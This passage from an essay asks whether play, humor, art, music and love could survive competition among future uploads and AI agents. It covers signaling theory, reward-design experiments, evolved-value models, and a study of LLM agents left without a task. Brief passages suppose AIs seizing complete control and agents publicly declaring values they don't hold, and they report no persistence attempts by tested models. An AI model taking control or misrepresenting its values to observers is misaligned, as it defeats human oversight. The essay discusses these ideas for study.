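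In one of his examples, a male of quality *q* who advertises at level *a* has a *q*^*a* chance of survival, and his number of mates is proportional to *p*³, where *p* is the quality females judge him to have. If the worst male has a 20 percent chance of survival, a male who could have had an 80 percent chance advertises so much that his chance falls to about 21 percent. He still leaves far more offspring than the worst male, because females rate him so much higher. If even worse males join the population, all the others advertise more, since each male has to outdo the one just below him.

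### An audit instead of a display

A cheaper proof of ability could replace this display. Suppose an auditor charges 1 to prove an agent's ability. An able agent then ends up 9 ahead with the audit, compared with 6 from improvising poems, so all able agents stop improvising them, even though nobody has banned the poems and listeners would still accept them as evidence of ability. The audit doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it costs able agents less than 4 and would cost unable agents more than 10 to fake.

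Some able agents may keep improvising because they love it for its own sake. Each poem then uses 3 more units of their resources than an equally able rival needs to win the same trust, and in the growth models such a difference can add up over time.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that signaling would protect play and art. One is that audits could replace signals. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and he thought future auditors might inspect a client's mind or body directly. Audits of uploaded minds would be cheaper still, because one audit could cover a thousand identical copies.

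Auditing works best on things that can be measured definitely, such as a bank balance. There is no comparable measure of wit or taste, so an auditor assessing an applicant's sense of humor would probably have to listen to the applicant tell jokes. The audit would then be a display of humor itself, only shorter. Auditing could still eliminate most of the activity, since an agent whose wit had been certified would not need to keep displaying it.

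Bostrom's second doubt was that many of nature's flamboyant displays exist to attract mates, while advanced agents may reproduce without sex. This weakens theories based on courtship more than it weakens signaling theories in general, because employers and allies also want to know whom they are dealing with, as in Spence's model of workers.

His third doubt was that many costly signals have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their wealth. Bostrom's other examples include fashion trends and the posturing that leads to gang violence. Future agents might likewise signal constantly without producing much that is valuable in itself.

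Competition between groups could improve the choice of signals. Individuals have no reason to abandon a display their group already trusts, so many different displays can be stable, like the many thresholds in Spence's model. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *Precis of 'The mating mind'* that groups whose members impress one another through generosity or good leadership should outlast groups whose displays are pure waste. This is a fair reason to expect fewer wasteful displays such as potlatches. But competition between groups favors displays that benefit the group, and singing may help a group less than building good bridges does.

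Bostrom later suggested that cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled good health, good standing and confidence in the future. If so, future agents might stay cheerful only as long as being cheerful made them popular.

### Honest signals can be cheap

How much an audit could save depends on how much signalers give up to display honestly, and biologists disagree about this. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and deny that Grafen's model supports it. In that model, males invest efficiently, balancing survival against mating, and they stay honest because a weak male who exaggerated would lose more than he gained. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also notes that Zahavi used the word "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of which conflict with Darwinian logic.

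In the poem example, the display is kept honest by its cost of 12 to people who can't improvise, not by its cost of 4 to people who can. Listeners could trust the poem just as much if skilled improvisers bore no cost, or even if they somehow gained 2 from improvising. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved that, in a broad class of signaling games, an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, including a negative one.

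*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment in Budapest in which 196 students played a signalling game for money. A sender of high or low quality chose a strong or weak signal, and a receiver decided whether to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints to the sender. Receivers succeeded if they gave it to high-quality senders and refused the others. In the condition that theory predicted would be honest, the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weak one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. The gap between these two extra costs affected honesty far more than the amount high-quality senders paid. Honesty stayed very high even when high-quality senders received 100 forints for sending the strong signal.

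Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want to replace costly signaling theory with a theory of trade-offs, in which one thing cannot increase without another decreasing. They point out that studies have failed to support costly signaling even for its standard examples, such as peacocks' trains and bowerbirds' bowers.

If they are right, audits would displace fewer displays than Bostrom's argument suggests. An audit that takes one unit of effort displaces a poem that takes able people four units, but not one that takes them half a unit. Quick humor is therefore safer than grand art, because a witty remark takes a witty person a few seconds, while a symphony takes even a gifted composer months.

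The Budapest researchers mention singing to attract mates as a signal that rewards the sender, but however much the singer enjoys it, singing takes time that could be used for something else. The display is a disadvantage in competition unless it takes nothing from growth or gives back as much as it takes.

### Play: practice and surprises

In the 1890s the German psychologist Karl Groos argued that young animals play to practice skills they will need as adults. A kitten that pounces on a leaf, for example, is practicing hunting. This explains why different species play differently and why the young play most. But play is often a strange way to practice, because animals exaggerate their movements, stop halfway and let weaker partners win.

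Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff (2001) proposed in *Mammalian Play* that play trains animals for the unexpected. A playing animal deliberately gives up some control, for example by throwing itself off balance or taking a bad position in a wrestling match, and then has to recover. It learns to move after a fall or a shock and to stay calm when things go wrong. On this view, letting a weaker partner win is part of the training, and an animal that always kept control would learn less.

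If play is practice for known tasks, future agents could replace it with drills, and a copy of a trained adult would need neither. Play as training for the unexpected is harder to replace, because nobody can list the surprises in advance, though an instructor or a random program could still produce them without anyone having fun. Some researchers regard the fun as a built-in reward for learning, which would matter most where nobody knows beforehand what is worth learning.

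Copying also changes how many agents have to play. Suppose one upload in a thousand spends a fifth of its time playing, and the other 999 start as copies of it, with everything it has learned. The lineage then spends only 0.02 percent of its time on play. If growth stops after the fastest lineage has multiplied its holdings by 10⁸⁰, the lineage that plays ends up with about 96 percent as much as a rival that never does. Play would survive as a specialist's job, though the other 999 would remember having played. How often the specialist had to train again would depend on how fast the world changed.

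Sport may also serve as display. Miller describes it as a form of sexual competition that doesn't kill the losers. This would also explain why people hate cheating, since it breaks the link between winning and ability, so spectators learn nothing. They could learn as much in less time by measuring strength and speed directly, unless they also wanted to see how the players behaved under pressure.

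### Humor: catching errors and showing wit

In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams explain humor as a reward for finding mistakes. A mind that has to act quickly fills gaps with guesses, and it takes some wrong guesses for facts. Mirth is the pleasure of discovering such a mistake. People feel it only if they had committed to the false assumption without noticing, and if discovering it does them no serious harm. Someone who hunts through the house for his glasses and then finds them on his head meets all these conditions.

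Jokes exploit the pleasure people take in finding their own mistakes, as sweets exploit the taste for sugar. A comedian plants a false assumption and then exposes it, so the audience enjoys correcting an error it would not otherwise have made. On this theory, humor has a function, but much of comedy is a by-product. An agent under competitive pressure could keep the pleasure of finding its mistakes and give up comedy, unless jokes also help it practice finding them.

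A very capable agent would still need some way to find its false assumptions. It could not compare all of its beliefs with one another, because a million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, so it would need something to direct the search and make it worth the effort. In people, mirth may help with this. A rule that ranked beliefs by how much damage an error would cause could also help, perhaps more, since people laugh at trivial mistakes and miss serious ones. Any agents that have to guess will probably still need to find false assumptions, but doing so doesn't clearly require anything like laughter.

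Miller treats humor mainly as a display of creative intelligence, and calls it the most sexually attractive kind of creativity. He estimates that ancestral couples talked for two hours a day over about three months before a pregnancy, so each partner spoke around a million words by which the other could judge them. People also know far more words than they need. The average vocabulary is about 60,000 words, but people can trade, give warnings and even write astronomy textbooks in Basic English, a simplified language from the 1920s with only 850.

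Basic English shows that people can get by with few words, but not that the rest exist for courtship. A precise word saves time and can prevent a misunderstanding, which helps colleagues as much as lovers. Miller concedes that he may have neglected other uses of language, such as teaching, making friends and trading. His theory works best for things that young adults do more than children or old people, so it fits humor less well, since small children already joke.

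Wit is a better display than most because it is easy for those who have it and very hard for those who don't. Jokes also lose their value as they go stale, so a dull person cannot rely on memorized ones for long. Wit might survive as a display among agents that choose allies for their quick thinking, even if they never choose mates. But agents that can inspect each other's minds would hardly need wit to judge how quickly others think.

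Miller also links creativity to the advantage of being unpredictable. Rivals can exploit a player who always makes the same move, so in many games the best strategy is partly random. Prey animals dodge erratically for the same reason, and he suggests that such habits prepared the way for human inventiveness. A software agent can get unpredictability from a random number generator with very little computation. This would replace the erratic part of wit but not whatever makes people laugh, since random moves are not funny.

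### Art: courtship and prestige

In 1897 Ernst Grosse, a German writer on art, argued that art must have a purpose, because otherwise natural selection would "long ago have rejected the peoples which wasted their force" on it. Bostrom later started from the same premise, that competition removes waste, but concluded that art could disappear. Miller quotes Grosse in *Aesthetic fitness* (2001) and proposes that art's purpose was courtship.

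His best animal example is the bowerbird. Males of these Australian and New Guinean species build elaborate structures that serve only to attract females. The golden bowerbird is nine inches long and builds a sort of gazebo up to nine feet high. Some males collect fresh flowers and berries and replace them when the colors fade. A good builder may mate with ten females in a day, while a poor one attracts none. Among ten bowerbird species and four related species that build no bowers, those with more complex bowers tended to have larger brains relative to body size, with a correlation of about 0.8.

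Miller thinks human art began as proof of a good brain and good genes. About half of all human genes affect how the brain grows, so a difficult piece of work tests for many genetic defects at once. Even if he is right, art would not serve this function for uploads, which would have no genes to advertise and could check copies for errors directly.

The archaeologist Larissa Mendoza Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, doubts that Miller is right about the past. Human fathers usually help to raise their children, unlike peacocks and bowerbirds, so women have good reason to care about what a man can provide. In many societies parents and other kin have arranged marriages, and they tend to prefer hard workers from good families to attractive partners. Miller's theory also leaves out much art. Children start making it long before puberty, women make as much of it as men, and the earliest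 art was probably meant for relatives and other social partners. Tests of whether art attracts partners today have had mixed results.

Straffon draws on Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who argued in 1899 that the rich waste money to display their status. She thinks art can take a lot of resources without revealing anything about genes. It may have started as personal ornament that showed which group people belonged to, which helped allies cooperate and made fights with strangers less likely. Because status also affects whom people marry, art can influence mate choice without having evolved for that purpose.

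This theory fits more of the evidence than the bowerbird comparison, but it gives little reason to expect art to survive. Agents can prove their wealth by showing their financial records. They can prove which group they belong to with a password or a cryptographic signature, which is easier to show than a necklace and much harder to copy. Prestige is harder to establish by direct proof, because it depends on what others admire. If future agents admire painters, painting will bring status, but if they admire only growth, they will compete for status by growing.

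### Music and the strength of groups

In *Music as a Coevolved System for Social Bonding* (2021), Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that people evolved to be musical because making music together bonds them. Monkeys bond by grooming, but they can groom only one partner at a time, while singing and dancing can bond a whole group at once. Music may have begun as a cultural invention, and selection may then have favored people who responded to it. A paper published alongside this one gave a rival account of music.

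Samuel Mehr and colleagues replied in *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* that this explanation is incomplete, because if loyalty to a group is an advantage, selection could make people loyal without hours of drumming. They proposed that music evolved as a signal that others can believe. Thirty people can dance in time only if they have practiced together, so their performance shows outsiders how large and well coordinated the group is. A lullaby shows a baby that a parent is close and paying attention, since it is hard to sing to a child while doing something else.

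The objection to the bonding theory is stronger for designed minds. Evolution had to work with the brains primates already had and perhaps could not produce loyalty directly, but engineers might be able to. However, if music was the most efficient way for human brains to bond, it could remain so for uploads as long as their minds closely resembled human ones.

The signals that Mehr and colleagues describe would fail for a different reason. Software agents could synchronize their movements perfectly at their first meeting, so dancing in step would prove nothing about shared history. In the earlier example, the cost to the unable would fall from 12 to almost nothing, and observers would stop believing the display. A lullaby would no longer prove the singer's attention if the singer could do ten other tasks at the same time. Groups would still need to judge one another's strength, but they would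 need a harder test.

### Art without a function

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that music is "auditory cheesecake". People enjoy cheesecake because it concentrates the sugar and fat they evolved to like in ripe fruit, nuts and meat. Music may similarly give pleasure by stimulating parts of the mind that evolved for language, emotional cries and recognizing sounds. Pinker explained much of the other arts in the same way, as products of a desire for status, a liking for promising landscapes and healthy faces, and the ability to make things.

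Miller objects that Pinker expected adaptations to be efficient and much the same in everyone, whereas sexual ornaments are supposed to be extravagant and to reveal differences between individuals. The objection removes one argument for the by-product theory, but it isn't evidence that art evolved as a sexual ornament.

If Pinker is right that art is a by-product, competition does not preserve it for its own sake. Art lasts as long as the tastes it exploits are useful and agents cannot easily have those tastes without wanting art. In people the two may be hard to separate, because someone who can follow the rise and fall of a voice will probably also respond to a melody. An upload that could edit its own mind might keep that ability and remove the desire for music, so by-products like art are less secure in minds that can be edited.

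In *Duck Sex, Aesthetic Evolution, and the Origin of Beauty*, the ornithologist Richard Prum (2014) defends a theory, dating back to the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, in which beauty doesn't have to indicate anything. Suppose some female birds like red tails and others like blue ones. Females who like red mate with red-tailed males, and their young tend to inherit both the red tail and the liking for it. Choosing red tails therefore also spreads the preference for red. The tails and the preference reinforce each other, and they can change together in any direction. Prum compares the process to a market bubble, in which prices rise because buyers expect others to pay more.

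He wants biologists to treat this as the null hypothesis and accept it until they have evidence against it. He complains that they now look for a link between an ornament and its owner's quality, and if they find none, they conclude that they haven't searched hard enough. His complaint is reasonable, but failing to find a link is weak support for his theory when the studies are small.

Miller once explained the growth of the human brain through the same feedback. He gave up that explanation because it predicts large differences between the sexes. But after correction for body size, men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimeters larger than women's, and the sexes show no apparent difference in general intelligence. He now thinks both sexes chose mates and displayed to attract them.

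The theory that beauty is arbitrary gives it a protection from competition that the other theories don't. A female who ignores the fashion and picks a plain, efficient male will have plain sons, whom other females reject. She will therefore tend to have fewer grandchildren, even though the taste she dropped is otherwise useless. But this disadvantage applies only to birds that have to find mates within the same population. It doesn't affect a separate lineage with no interest in tails, or an upload that reproduces by copying itself.

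Something similar could happen in a market. As long as enough buyers love songs, songwriters can earn a living and compete with anyone. But the buyers spend money on songs while their rivals invest it, so artists could keep making a living from art only if their audience could afford to keep buying it.

### Love: promises that nobody has to calculate

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained love as a solution to a problem of trust. Suppose two people can build a life together if each invests 6, and each gets 10 if both stay. If one leaves, the other gets nothing back. A calculating partner will leave as soon as someone better turns up, which happens, say, half the time. The other can then expect a return of only 5 on an investment of 6, so a sensible person would not invest.

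Someone in love doesn't keep looking for a better partner. If love makes a person turn down nine out of ten better offers, the chance of leaving falls from 50 to 5 percent. The other partner can then expect to get back 9.5 for the 6 they put in, so the partnership is worth starting. People who love miss some good offers, but they can form partnerships that calculating people cannot. This works only if the feeling is not itself a calculation, because someone who loved for the benefits would stop loving when the benefits stopped.

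Others also have to be able to recognize sincere feeling. Frank pointed to blushes, expressions and tones of voice that people find hard to control. These signs are imperfect, so fakers can do well when nearly everyone is sincere and nobody bothers to check. As fakers become more common, careful checking becomes worthwhile and the sincere do better, so Frank expected a lasting mixture of both.

Future agents might be able to prove their commitments directly. Bostrom suggested that the permanent alliances he imagined might rely on scanning minds and altering motives. Two agents bound in this way would not need love to trust each other. If proving commitment reduced each agent's gain by 0.2 and the chance of leaving fell to zero, each would gain 3.8 from the partnership, compared with 3.5 for a couple in love. A contract could also let either partner accept a much better offer if they fully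 compensated the other, which would leave nobody worse off.

The same scanning would help people who sincerely love each other. If anyone could verify love, fakers would no longer benefit from pretending, and sincere couples would not have to prove themselves through years of courtship. Verified love would then compete with verified contracts, and its disadvantage would be whatever it involves beyond a contract, such as the time couples spend together and the good offers they refuse.

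Altered motives might also be a kind of love. An agent that permanently cares about its ally's welfare, and would go on caring if the alliance stopped benefiting it, has much of what people mean by the word. But Bostrom's scenario doesn't require this. A permanent motive to obey the terms of the alliance would work just as well, and so would collateral that an agent forfeits if it cheats.

Love may also keep parents together while their children are helpless, but agents that reproduce by copying adults would have no helpless children to raise. Miller adds that kindness and fidelity may be displays, since only those with something to spare can be generous.

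In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides start their account of friendship from a problem bankers face. People most need help when they are least likely to repay it, so a calculating lender will turn them away. A friend who regards them as irreplaceable will help anyway. Insurance can provide some of this help to people who can predict their misfortunes, and in a lineage with a thousand identical members, few are irreplaceable.

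Contracts and insurance both depend on people foreseeing what may go wrong. Two agents who set out to settle a distant star system cannot foresee every emergency, and an ally who merely obeys their contract can let a partner die in a situation it doesn't mention. An ally who cares about the partner will try to help anyway. This makes concern for a partner's welfare harder to replace than the rest of love, and agents could keep that concern without jealousy, longing or a desire for each other's company.

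## Computer models and AI systems: why agents do things for their own sake

Like concern for a friend, enjoyment may be useful because agents can't foresee everything. An agent that could foresee every consequence would need only one goal, its own fitness, and would eat, play or make friends exactly when doing so increased its fitness. Real agents foresee little and don't live long. Computer experiments and economic models suggest that such agents do better if they like some things for their own sake, but that this advantage could disappear in agents that foresee far more.

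### Rewards that evolution would choose

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Programmers usually set the reward to match the task, such as one point for winning a game. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguished reward, which an agent learns to pursue during its life, from fitness, which measures how well its whole life went. They searched for the reward that leads to the highest fitness.

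Take a learning agent *A*, a set *R* of possible reward functions, a probability distribution *P* over environments, and a fitness function *F*. Draw an environment *w* from *P* and let the agent live in it, learning from a reward function *r*. This produces a history *h*, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. The optimal reward function *r*\* is the one with the highest average fitness over many such lives:

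*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *w* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *w*⟩

One of the functions in *R* rewards exactly what fitness measures. If fitness is the number of children, for example, it gives one point per birth. By definition, the optimal reward function does at least as well as this one on average, because the search could have picked this one. The experiments tested whether some other reward function does better, and what it rewards.

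The first experiment takes place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the grid's corners each contain a box. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step. An open box has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. An agent's fitness is the number of times it eats.

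The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, but not on where the agent was, so each agent had to learn the way to the boxes. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than any that rewarded only eating, and it also favored opening boxes. When food was available throughout, a meal brought a reward of 0.3 or 0.7, depending on whether both boxes were open. A hungry agent also received 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, and a small penalty the rest of the time. In the version with empty boxes, opening one only reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01, but this was enough to keep agents moving from box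 to box. They found no food for the first half of their lives, but when it appeared, they already knew how to get it.

Agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average, although walking to the other box is usually quicker. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best one, but they ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

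Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening as play. It resembles practice more than the deliberate loss of control that some biologists see in animal play, since the agent rehearses exactly what it will need later. But its function is hidden, and an observer who watched only the first half of the agent's life would see it put effort into an activity with no apparent benefit.

### Novelty for an agent with a bad memory

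The second experiment uses a smaller grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

This agent plans ahead, but it treats its current observation as all the information it needs. It keeps no record of which corridors it has just checked, and its model of the world predicts food where it has found food before. The researchers let the reward combine eating and novelty. The novelty bonus for an action in a given square was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. The bonus was 0 for an action last taken one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

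| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and hardly ate. The best combination of rewards weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

In the same experiment, an agent could do without the taste for novelty if it knew the rules and had just enough memory to recall which corridors it had checked since its last meal. It would need between eight and nine steps per worm on average, so it could eat about 1,150 in a lifetime, almost three times as many as the novelty seeker.

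Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. In the first experiment, the limit was a short life. Given enough time in an unchanging environment, a suitable learner rewarded only for eating would also have found the best behavior. In the second, the limit was the agent's faulty model of the world. Singh and colleagues add that the extra reward has to last. A liking for boxes that faded with experience would be little use to an agent whose boxes stay empty for half its life.

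*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same point with a more ordinary need, thirst. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Every reward function that produced fitter agents than the best one based only on eating also penalized thirst itself. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst spent too much time drinking.

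In all these experiments, a search program chose among rewards for very simple agents in tiny worlds. The results show that a taste for something without immediate benefit can raise fitness, but not that the agent enjoys it. The novelty bonus is just one division and one subtraction. If people value play for the joy, an agent could receive the bonus and still lack what they value.

### Liking as a correction for mistakes

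Economists have reached similar conclusions about human tastes. In *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, but it sees only imperfect signs of *p* and *q*. The agent values survival at 1, and evolution can also give it a liking *y* for accepting, whatever the outcome.

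Let Δ be the true advantage of accepting, *p* − *q*, and let *δ* be the agent's estimate of it. The agent accepts if *δ* + *y* is above zero, so it is undecided when *δ* = −*y*. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best liking satisfies

𝔼[Δ | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting the option is as good, on average, as refusing it. If the agent already judges such cases correctly, the best liking is zero, but if it underrates the option in those cases, a positive liking corrects the mistake.

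In one of their examples, *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly, while *q* is always one third. The agent doesn't know this and judges *q* by a signal that is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best liking for accepting turns out to be one third. The chances of survival follow from these figures:

| | Agent judges *q* by noise | Agent knows *q* |
|---|---|---|
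| No liking for the act | 50% | 55.6% |
| Liking worth one third | 52.5% | 50% |

The liking helps an agent that doesn't know *q* but harms one that does, because it makes the informed agent always accept, even when that agent can see that accepting is dangerous. If both kinds of agent competed, selection would favor the liking among the uninformed and remove it among the informed, although the option is the same for both.

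On this theory, the strength of a taste for an activity depends on how badly agents misjudge it in close cases, rather than on how much good the activity does. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people would need no separate taste for courtship if they liked sex and knew that courtship led to it. People's love of play would then suggest that, without it, their ancestors would have played too little, which could be true even if play was only slightly useful.

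Evolution can more easily give people a taste for a food than knowledge of why it is good for them. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, but a brain born knowing about vitamin A and how it affects health and births would require a vast number of coordinated changes. People also can't learn such connections quickly enough by trial and error.

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, add that the right action changes faster than genes can adapt. People once gained status by clearing fields and now might do so by learning a programming language. Genes can't adapt in time to reward each of these activities, but they can reward status itself. This makes broad tastes, such as those for friendship or curiosity, more likely to last than a taste for one particular dance.

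Robson and Samuelson's model is less encouraging about happiness. It assumes that the brain can produce only a limited range of satisfaction and cannot reliably tell apart options that feel nearly the same. The best design therefore makes feelings differ most between the options a person currently faces, and adjusts them as circumstances change. Anticipating these adjustments would distort people's earlier choices, so people evolve to misjudge how satisfied they will be. Robson and Samuelson mention the many people who expect to be much happier in California, although its residents are no happier than anyone else.

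In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2004) present a model in which the best happiness function has only two levels. A person feels as good as possible if the result beats expectations and as bad as possible if it falls short. Since expectations rise with success, lasting improvements bring only temporary joy. The model covers decisions too complicated for evolution to hardwire, unlike the heartbeat. Feelings in this model serve to keep people trying, so competition might preserve enjoyment without preserving contentment.

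### Agents that value their own spread

These models are a problem for anyone who hopes that hidden functions will protect play and love. Samuelson and Swinkels state that an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it only maximizes its expected number of descendants than if it also cares about eating or sex. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a creature that cares only about reproducing. It would eat fatty food as long as this helped it reproduce, stop once it learned that the food no longer helped, and never invent condoms or cookies.

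Genes have not produced this creature so far. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) argued that "maximize your long term domination of the population" is too abstract a value for genes to code for, so life has relied on more direct values that serve the same end. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will probably know that they simply value having more descendants. He reasoned that one abstract goal should guide them better through varied and changing surroundings than the present jumble of habits and desires. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

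He expects it to hold for artificial as well as biological descendants, and for groups that reproduce as units. A government that controlled reproduction would not prevent it, since selection would then favor those who were good at winning its approval. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilization, would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens, and might lead to slow decay. He doesn't think the escape is worth these drawbacks.

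Hanson's prediction depends on how well future agents can work out what will help them spread. An agent can know that it wants descendants without knowing whether an evening with friends will lead to more or fewer of them in a thousand years. Even a very capable agent might therefore need rough guides. Samuelson and Swinkels also note that thinking takes a lot of resources, and that human brains use an unusual amount of energy. An agent that runs on few resources and has a simple job might do better with a few built-in tastes than with a mind that calculates everything.

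But several of the obstacles that made tastes useful would shrink for software. An upload could copy what its predecessor had learned instead of starting over, as people do, with only their genes. It could also follow a rough rule, such as spending one evening a week with allies, and drop it when it stopped working. People can't drop a taste so easily, which is why they have kept their appetite for sugar long after it became bad for them. Selection might therefore favor agents with rules they can revise.

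Hanson softened his forecast in a later post, *More On Evolved Values*. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. Deep down, an agent might care only about its long-run influence, but it would publicly declare other values to show which allies it supports. Different coalitions would hold different things sacred, so evolved values might look less alien than he had thought.

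This would leave more room for art and friendship, at least in public. Hanson notes that agents must stay closer to their declared values when others can monitor their decisions. A coalition that declared music sacred might then have to make some, but each member would gain by making only as much as its allies demanded.

### Exploring without fun

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that agents could do without the feeling of curiosity. Curiosity seems harder to replace than most tastes, because nobody can know the value of a discovery beforehand, but agents can estimate the value of information, meaning how much it would improve their decisions.

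Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could get the benefits of curiosity without enjoying exploration. Someone might object that curiosity leads people to investigate an odd patch of earth for no reason, and sometimes they find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can learn from such cases that information often turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It can then decide to investigate odd patches whenever this takes little effort, and refine the policy as results come in. They compare adding pleasure to this policy with taking a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors when they need to get in, and someone who loved doing it might keep opening the door instead of driving.

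In the worm experiment, however, the agent got stuck because its model of the world was wrong. If it had used the same model to estimate the value of information, that estimate could have been wrong too. The novelty bonus worked because it didn't depend on the model. Any agent that might be badly wrong without knowing it therefore has a reason to explore more than its own estimates would justify. But a fixed rule to set aside some time for exploration would give the same protection, and following it need not involve any feeling.

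Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about boredom in 2009. People want a steady stream of new experiences, but only certain kinds. According to MinibearRex's 2013 summary of *In Praise of Boredom*, they want to get bored with replaying the same video game level, even if the pixels change color, but not with breathing or thinking. An agent only has to explore enough to find something good, and after that it gains most by repeating the best thing it has found.

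Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecakes and has a billion galaxies to make them from. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those until the end of time. Its life would have variety only during the search, and by its own standards it would be making no mistake.

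Competition might keep agents exploring for longer, perhaps indefinitely, because rivals keep developing new strategies and old solutions stop working. But a few specialists could do the exploring for everyone, as with play, and they would explore whatever might improve their competitive position, which would include new melodies only if somebody had a use for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to friendship, honor and humor. They consider humor a particularly clear case because scientists still disagree about what it evolved to do. If AIs with very different goals took complete control, Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect humor to survive. They accept that a language model may come to value useful habits from training for their own sake, as happened in humans, though these would probably differ from human drives. An AI that could edit itself might also replace an inefficient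 drive with a calculation. It is less certain that it would want to, because an agent that valued curiosity for its own sake would have a reason to keep it.

### What language models do without a task

Some AI systems can now act for long periods, so researchers can watch what they do when nobody gives them any work. The results are hard to apply to Bostrom's argument. Language models learn from human text, so what they write about curiosity or friendship may be imitation. They also don't form a population under free competition, because developers decide how to train them and which ones to keep, and customers decide which ones to pay for. A model that tells good jokes may spread because people like jokes, but that doesn't show whether humor would survive in a world where human preferences no longer matter.

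In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of that year three times each, with a prompt telling them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model could store notes and message a human operator, but could not act on the outside world. After each response, the program restarted the model with its earlier messages and notes, for ten cycles in all.

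The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the model gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, and wrote a program to test it, but had no way to run the program. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini, for instance, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the model wrote philosophy, mostly about its own nature. The two OpenAI models gave themselves projects in all six of their runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote philosophy in all three of its runs.

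No run included a request for more abilities or an attempt to continue after the session ended. The models did not become fitness-maximizers when given free time, but they had hardly any means of spreading. They also did not fall idle, and many of the runs resemble scientific discovery or philosophy, both of which are on Bostrom's list of activities that could be lost.

The prompt weakens this evidence. In it, Szeider described the model as designed for "continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" A model that follows instructions would then explore, whatever it would otherwise do. He also set the models to respond with little or no randomness, which may partly explain why runs of the same model were similar. He attributes the patterns to training on human writing and doesn't claim that the models are conscious.

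The models all learned from human text, yet some produced only projects and others only philosophy. Szeider suggests that training gave the OpenAI models a strong bias toward completing tasks. If so, training for useful work can affect what an agent does even when it has no work. An economy that selected agents for usefulness might therefore also change what they do in their free time, without anyone intending it.

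### Does training make creative work more alike?

Developers also train models to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters tend to agree about what is good, this training could favor safe, familiar answers and gradually remove unusual ones. Variety would then disappear because it doesn't improve a model's ratings, which would resemble Bostrom's scenario on a small scale.

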